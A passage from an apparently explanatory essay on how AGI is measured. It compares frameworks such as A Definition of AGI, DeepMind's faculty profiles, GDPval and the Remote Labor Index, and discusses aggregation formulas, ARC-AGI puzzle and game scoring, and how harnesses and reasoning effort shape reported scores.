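| Auditory processing | transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but did not improve at storing new memories. The table dates from 2025 and both models are now old, so it doesn't show what current systems can do.

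*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks, gives a few examples of each, and leaves people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Because the questions are not fixed, developers will find it harder to train a model for them, but two careful graders could give the same system different totals.

The weights are equal only at the top level. Reasoning has five parts, including induction, worth 4 points, and planning, worth 1. Speed has ten tests worth 1 point each, and one of them involves drawing circles with a mouse as fast as possible, so planning counts as much as drawing circles. This is a side effect of giving speed a tenth of the score, and I doubt anyone would defend it as a judgement about intelligence.

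A theory of human differences may also leave out abilities that a machine needs. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, which finds the ways people differ. An ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, such as following who is speaking at a dinner table, may therefore never show up as a factor, even though a machine could lack it.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Unlike the other list, this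 one has separate entries for attention and social cognition but not for mathematics. If both lists gave each entry a tenth of the total, the same system could get quite different totals.

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not proposing a total score. They would give the system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

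Under the framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. At least half of the people in the sample would fail this standard, and in practice most would, because few people are above average at ten different things. A system that passed would be more evenly able than a typical person. Perhaps no one reaches the framework's highest profile, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

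The framework is mostly a plan for now, and in March 2026 half of it lacked good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Paid work

If AGI means being able to do people's jobs, official statistics and online marketplaces supply something close to a list of tasks to test. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. The tasks came from the US Department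 of Labor's list for each occupation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified them. This left 44 occupations out of the 831 for which they had wage data.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals compared the models' products with the human ones without being told which was which. On a public subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of cases.

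GDPval uses wages to select occupations but not to weight their scores. The public subset has five tasks for every occupation, so an occupation with a huge payroll has the same influence on the score as one with a much smaller payroll. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge large omissions within the 44 occupations. GDPval has no manual work and no tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of this context.

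*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations to the list, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The new tasks take experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and typically come with six reference files instead of one. They broaden the coverage to 80 occupations, but they are not a sample weighted by economic value either.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started instead from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded categories that need physical labour, those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and those that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. That left 43. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, added projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable projects, such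 as those that required interaction with people. The final 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories and include animation, architecture and product design.

Their main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects in which human graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

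GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both presented as measures of economically valuable work, yet in 2025 the best models scored nearly 50% on GDPval and almost zero on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web, whereas their index tests whole projects. These projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, compared with 7 hours for GDPval's tasks, and often required video, audio or 3D models. Someone who saw only one of these results would have badly misjudged how close AI was to doing people's jobs.

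The rise to 41.3% is very fast progress, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The sample leaves out most of Upwork's categories, and the freelancers chose which past projects to offer, so jobs that went wrong are probably rare in it. The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever its price. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, while the average cost was about $630. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues also measure dollars earned for this reason.

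### What the samples leave out

The gaps are largest in the abilities that are hardest to test on a computer in one sitting.

| Approach | Physical skill | Long-term learning | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | only as a simulation | included | included, with a tiny weight |
| AGI Score | none | 10 points for storing memories | 2 points for inferring what others think, and parts of other tests |
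| DeepMind's framework | motor control, but no detailed treatment of touch | a separate faculty, with few good tests | a separate faculty, with few good tests |
| GDPval | none | none, since each task stands alone | no communication with people |
| Remote Labor Index | none | none, since each project stands alone | no projects that require interaction with people |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. *A Definition of AGI* excludes movement and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the body. That is reasonable for a cognitive definition of AGI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test paid work, but they can't support claims about physical jobs such as plumbing.

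Leaving out long-term learning is a bigger problem for tests of paid work, because hardly any office job consists of unrelated tasks. Employees get better partly by remembering what a client disliked last month. A system could do well on each of GDPval's tasks separately and still make the same mistake every week in an actual job.

### Predicting success from an item's demands

Evaluators can learn more from an imperfect sample if they know what makes each item hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed "general scales" for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand, such as reasoning or specialised knowledge. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every item. Evaluators then check how often a system succeeds at each level, and define its ability on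 that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They also train a program to predict from an item's ratings whether the system will get it right.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3 on the reasoning scale and 5 on the knowledge scale. It will probably correctly answer a legal question that demands level 2 reasoning and level 4 knowledge, but probably fail one that demands level 4 reasoning and level 2 knowledge. The model's average score on a legal benchmark would give the same forecast for both questions.

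Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual items better than rival methods that did not use the ratings, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used in training. With this method, the sample of tasks in a benchmark does not need to match the full task space as closely. If a benchmark has too many easy items, an evaluator can still estimate performance on hard ones, provided that the benchmark contains enough hard items to learn from.

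However, the method cannot measure an ability that no item requires. If every item is a self-contained question, for example, the ratings will not show how well a system remembers instructions from a week earlier.

### One number for many abilities

Evaluators usually average the scores. If system A scores 60 on each of ten abilities, and system B scores 100 on five and 20 on the other five, both have an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 60. That average doesn't show that B is very poor at half of what the test covers.

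Other averages separate them. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both equal the arithmetic mean when all the scores are the same and fall below it when they differ.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 44.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 33.3 |

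Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice for AGI because it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. In people, he points out, abilities depend on each other, and reasoning suffers when working memory is poor. He uses a formula that includes all three means as special cases:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

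Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls toward −∞, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. System A still gets 60 on this measure, and System B gets about 45.

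He then applied the measure to the scores in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 fell from 58% to 24%, mainly because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. The 58% is his figure for the arithmetic mean; the total in the table is 57%.

However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Without this substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% instead of 16%. The choice of number matters a lot. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and his overall measure about 36%. It is hard to see how any test of memory could justify choosing one number over the other.

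Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, whereas the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. A large jump is appropriate if memory limits all the other abilities. But the formula would produce the same jump if any of the ten abilities, including speed, rose from 0% to 30%.

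To support these scores with outside evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This evidence is weak because percentages on different tests have no common unit and he uses a different benchmark for each model. On an easier set of puzzles, GPT-5's score would have been closer to the arithmetic mean.

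Any such formula also involves a value judgement about which weaknesses matter and how much. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that its equal weights are one of many reasonable options, and Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. Many developers and journalists rank models using the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which makes very different choices. It gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and consists mainly of English text. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't list coding as one of its ten abilities, and it gives a tenth of the AGI Score to long-term memory storage, which the index doesn't score separately.

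Some weightings are better than others for a given purpose. Someone who wants to forecast the effect of AI on wages has a good reason to weight tasks by what employers pay for them. But one serious failure refutes the claim that a system matches an educated adult in every ability, however high its average score. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system that scores 90% in total but zero on memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

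## Novelty: testing how fast a system learns

Since nobody can test a system on every task, some researchers prefer to test how well it learns tasks that are new to it. Chollet, the designer of the ARC puzzles, made the case for this in 2019. He thought that most AI benchmarks measured skill, and that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can raise it by building knowledge of a task into a system, as the programmers of chess computers did, or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice.

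Suppose two people become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred thousand. They would get the same score on a test of chess skill, although the first person learns faster. The difference in practice can be far larger between two machines, because a company can always buy more data.

This is the reasoning behind his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His formula, without the weights on different tasks and an average over possible courses of training, is

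intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much more the test requires than what was enough to succeed in training. If two systems become equally skilled at the same tasks, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one is a hundredth as intelligent by this measure.

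All these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so the result cannot be computed, and neither can Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. An evaluator can still try to hold priors and experience roughly constant, which is Chollet's main requirement for an ideal test. The test should state exactly what knowledge it assumes and limit practice, so that a system cannot raise its score just by training on more data. The tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who know the tasks can solve them and build in the solutions. To compare people and machines fairly, the test should assume only knowledge that all people share and require no more practice than a person could manage. Chollet also wants repeatable results and evidence of what the scores predict, as psychologists do for their tests.

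*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about François Chollet's theory, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but presents efficient learning as one manifestation of it. That justifies testing how efficiently a system learns, but not treating the score as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

### The puzzles

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes its format. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

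An invented puzzle shows the steps:

1. In the first pair, a red square outline becomes yellow inside. The rule might be to fill in squares, to fill in any shape or to colour the middle of the grid.
2. In the second pair, an L-shaped outline in a corner also becomes yellow inside. The rule therefore doesn't depend on squares or on the middle of the grid.
3. In the third pair there are two outlines, one of which has a gap in its side. Only the other becomes yellow inside, so an outline has to be closed.
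4. The new grid has five outlines, two of them with gaps. The test-taker fills in the three closed ones and has to get every cell right.

Solving this puzzle requires no language or facts, only ideas such as inside and outside. Psychologists call these ideas Core Knowledge. They include simple geometry, counting and the notion of an object, and children usually acquire them before age four. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help. Three examples are also far too few for methods that learn from millions. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

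ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. Some puzzles apply several rules in sequence, and others contain symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for the older ones, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans because it kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so one that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, and an ordinary person might score well below 100%.

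### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The table shows the winning scores on hidden puzzles in the main public competitions.

| Year | Benchmark | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 30% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Two teams shared first place in 2023, according to ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score was still only about 34% by early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. This was good evidence for Chollet's argument, because the extra data and computing had added very little skill on his test despite large gains on others.

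Two techniques then raised scores substantially. In test-time training, a system adjusts its own network on a puzzle's examples before answering. The 2024 winners used it, and another team reached 55.5% but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its solution. In the other technique, a language model reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, on a different hidden set and with far more computing power than the competition allowed. ARC Prize (2025) called ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark that showed exactly when AI moved beyond pure memorisation.

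Scores fell sharply when the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia called NVARC, combined test-time training with many artificial puzzles, at a cost of about $0.20 per test puzzle. Commercial models cannot enter because ARC Prize's rules forbid internet access and require open-source solutions, but they were already scoring higher at a higher cost. The start-up Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% with software that made it check and revise its answers, which increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. By late December 2025, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

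Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won in December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) likewise reports that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, in which several copies of a freely available language model each wrote and tested programs to turn the first grid into the second. A further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices, none of them decisive.

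Part of the year's improvement probably came from better general models. Frieder's model had 176 billion parameters before compression, whereas NVARC's had 4 billion. But a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. That score would have beaten the previous year's winner if the two sets of puzzles are equally hard.

### Games without instructions

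ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

The puzzles give the solver all the necessary information, while in a game the player has to find it by trying things out, then guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Only modelling, which means working out how the game behaves, was central to the earlier versions.

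Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that even random play sometimes completes, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", which would reward knowledge of human culture. They also checked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, that program length can show how much is really new.

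There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public set should not help much.

To calibrate the games, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game that the foundation accepted, and at least two had to complete every level.

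### Counting actions

The foundation held a trial competition in the summer of 2025 with a few early games. The winning entry used a network that predicted which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on hidden games. Like the runner-up, it explored as many possibilities as it could to find a winning combination. A person who won that way would not seem to have understood the game, so the final scoring rule penalises wasted moves.

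The rule is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and running code are free.

The foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and sets h to the middle person's count. When the number of people is even, it uses the second of the two in the middle, such as the third of four. People who failed the level don't affect h, so an AI that matches this baseline has matched a typical successful player, who is probably better at the game than a typical person.

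The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the score for the whole game. The report gives the highest possible score for a level as 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which gives about 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, which is the report's example, the first level has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. The score for the game is the weighted average of the level scores, but it cannot exceed the total weight of the levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. These examples follow from the formula:

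| Performance in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| All five levels, with as many actions as the baseline | 100% |
| First four levels, with far fewer actions than the baseline | 66.7% |
| First three levels, with as many actions as the baseline | 40% |
| All five levels, with twice as many actions as the baseline | 25% |

The last system learned the whole game but scores lower than one that never got past the third level. Without the squaring, it would have scored 50% and ranked higher. The foundation squares the ratio to separate near-human play from much clumsier play. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who cared more about whether an AI could eventually master a new task would choose a different rule.

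A system can also score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. Under the formula, if it reaches the cap on the first four levels, it can use about 68% more actions than the baseline on the fifth. If each level were capped at 115%, as stated in the text, it could use about 20% more.

To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human median on a level. The report treats the effect on scores as negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But the levels come in order, so a model that was very slow to understand the first level, but would then have played perfectly, would seem to lose the points for the later levels too, which carry most of the weight.

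When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under the more favourable of two harnesses. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected models to still need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, reports that brute-force methods still do, but that the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

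This result does not show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, but the scoring rule counts only the moves made during the game. It leaves out what a system learned before the first move, which for a language model is a great deal. The comparison with people is fair only if the games are so unfamiliar that this earlier training helps little.

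### Whether training can replace learning

Hidden puzzles prevent developers from training on the answers, but Chollet and colleagues think models can now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without seeing the hidden puzzles. They call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model will have practised something close to almost any puzzle in the hidden set, so it has little left to learn during the test. Chollet has complained that developers can raise a model's skill on other benchmarks by training it on more data, and the same complaint applies to his own benchmarks.

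Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data, but much weaker evidence that this made the hidden puzzles easy, since the public puzzles had been online since 2019. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the size of the effect or tell whether developers intended it.

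The same doubt applies even more strongly to the rise from 24.03% to 91.25%, because competitors build their systems specifically for these puzzles. The foundation excludes systems specially prepared for the benchmark from its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, because it takes general intelligence to mean coping with problems one was not prepared for. By that standard, the competition scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, though the engineering is impressive.

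CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, even though it starts untrained on every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. A large training set cannot explain this result, so CompressARC is remarkably efficient in Chollet's sense, but only at ARC puzzles. His definition averages efficiency over a wide range of tasks, which a benchmark with a single format cannot test.

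ARC-AGI-3 was designed partly in response to overfitting, so its private games deliberately differ from the public ones. The foundation also asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. This suggests that preparation for particular games does not transfer reliably to others. However, a developer who has seen the format can still prepare more broadly by generating thousands of new games in the same style. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises only to discount it as far as possible.

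Pfister and Jud made a more basic criticism of the format in *OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025). They argued that ARC puzzles are unusual because a system can solve them by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations and checking each against the examples. People can rarely test solutions to real problems in advance like this, since a manager, for example, cannot try a thousand reorganisations of a company and keep the best one.

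This criticism only partly applies to the games, since each attempt uses up actions and there are no worked examples to check against. But a system that has worked out the rules can build its own copy of the game and search for a solution there without lowering its score. Astra did something like this when ARC Prize gave it a sandbox for running code. It wrote models of the games, as well as search programs and planners, including a maze solver for a game with guards and moving patrols. Building an accurate copy requires understanding the game, so this is not cheating. However, the method works because the games follow fixed rules, unlike the employees of a company.

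ARC scores may also depend on perception as much as on learning. A game screen has 4,096 cells, and a model that doesn't notice that twelve of them form a moving object will play badly however well it can plan. In 2025 the foundation commended a paper titled *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*. But it argues that models can perceive the game screens well enough, citing the jump from 0% to 97.1% as evidence.

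That evidence is not conclusive, because the Duke harness lets the model run Python code on its record of past screens. Code can pick out a moving object by comparing two screens, so the harness may have made up for poor perception. A better check would give a model an accurate list of the objects on each screen, with no other help. If its score rose sharply, poor perception was limiting it, and a low score on the ordinary version would be poor evidence that it learns slowly.

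### After ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after Astra's result, though it considered the result meaningful progress. It pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals.

In December 2024, well before these results, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. New versions of ARC are attempts to find such tasks, so issuing a harder test whenever a model passes the last one is consistent with his criterion, even if it may look like changing the standard. But a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas or had not looked in the right places.

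The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. This fits the foundation's remark in September that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation. The plan may fit less well with Chollet's criterion, because most people find it hard to come up with a genuinely new idea. If people also find the tasks hard, a model's failure will not be evidence that it is less capable than they are.

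## Test conditions: software, effort and cost

Evaluators usually publish a score under the name of a model, but the score also depends on the harness, tools, amount of reasoning and budget. ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually well-documented example because several groups have run the same models on its games under different conditions.

### What the harness forgot

In spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reviewed 160 replays to find out why. Most often, a model identified what a key did without working out its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus had identified by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never used them together to copy the target picture. Models also misidentified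 the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and often completed a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

ARC Prize presented these as failures of the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) put much of the blame on the harness. After every move, the official harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, which left room for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

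OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the record, and compaction replaces a record that has grown too long with a summary. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. OpenAI gave only the combined effect on the score, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

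Forgetting may well explain why some models learned so little from one level to the next, but it doesn't explain everything ARC Prize saw. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong hypothesis about what clicking did, then lost the second by sticking to it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's newer model, Claude Opus 5, but the scores can't show which model was better because the two models had different harnesses and played different games. Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games, which seem to be harder, since Sol scored only 7.8% on them with the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort, at least one step below the maximum.

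### Two harnesses, one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it keeps during a game. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

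| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by almost half. The evaluator pays for every call to the model, and a model that plans badly needs more moves and therefore more calls. Better planning can therefore lower the total cost even if each move costs more. For example, a game of 50 moves at 15 cents each costs $7.50, while one of 100 moves at 10 cents each costs $10.

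On the older ARC puzzles, extra thinking raised the cost and could not save moves, because there were none. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

With the adapter, Astra's reasoning effort made hardly any difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness. Constantin also reports that in the cases where Astra won with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

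The headline goes too far, though. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory and scored 38.3% on easier games. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but Sol would not have reached that score with it.

Constantin's better point is that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, while Sol scored 7.8% without it. Many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared the two scores. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. That comparison assumes the standard harness stayed the same over the summer, but descriptions of it differ. In OpenAI's July description, old notes eventually drop out of the record, while in ARC Prize's September description, the notes a model chooses last the whole game.

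### Adding tools

People have built more helpful harnesses than either of ARC Prize's. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran OpenAI's models on the public games inside Codex, the company's software for programming agents. Codex gave the models Python and files that lasted throughout a game.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games | Score |
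|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, with the most demanding instructions | about 99% |

The three runs differ in more than the tools. Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, while ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the median number of actions humans take. Sol is also newer than the public games, so its training data might have included them. Rodionov claims only that Sol has saturated the public set, meaning that scores on those games can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

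His main experiment shows more about which parts of a harness help. He compared four sets of instructions. The first had the agent describe the game's rules in words. The second also had it write a program that simulated the game. The third added reminders to simplify the program, and the fourth gave the agent tools for replaying its past moves in the program and checking that every predicted screen matched the real one. He tried each version with two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of effort.

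The version with checking always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. Requiring a program did not reliably help, since GPT-5.5 did better with words alone at both levels of effort. A better model or more effort raised the score under every version, often by more than changing the instructions did. Later, at maximum effort, Sol finished every public level with the simplest instructions, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

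Some parts of a harness become less important as models improve. Memory may be an exception, because even a very intelligent model can't use information that the harness has discarded. Rodionov's agents kept their files and their conversation in all four versions, and Astra still lost more than a third of its score without the adapter.

### The standings in December

ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.95% for the older GPT-6, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The list has one column for these scores and does not name the harness. Faisal also gives scores with the standard harness for three of the models.

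| Model | Standard harness | Score on ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |

Astra and Argon got their high scores with provider adapters, and Fable presumably did too. The ranking depends on the harness. With the standard harness, Fable leads Astra by 11 points and Argon by 31. With adapters, Fable trails Astra and is level with Argon.

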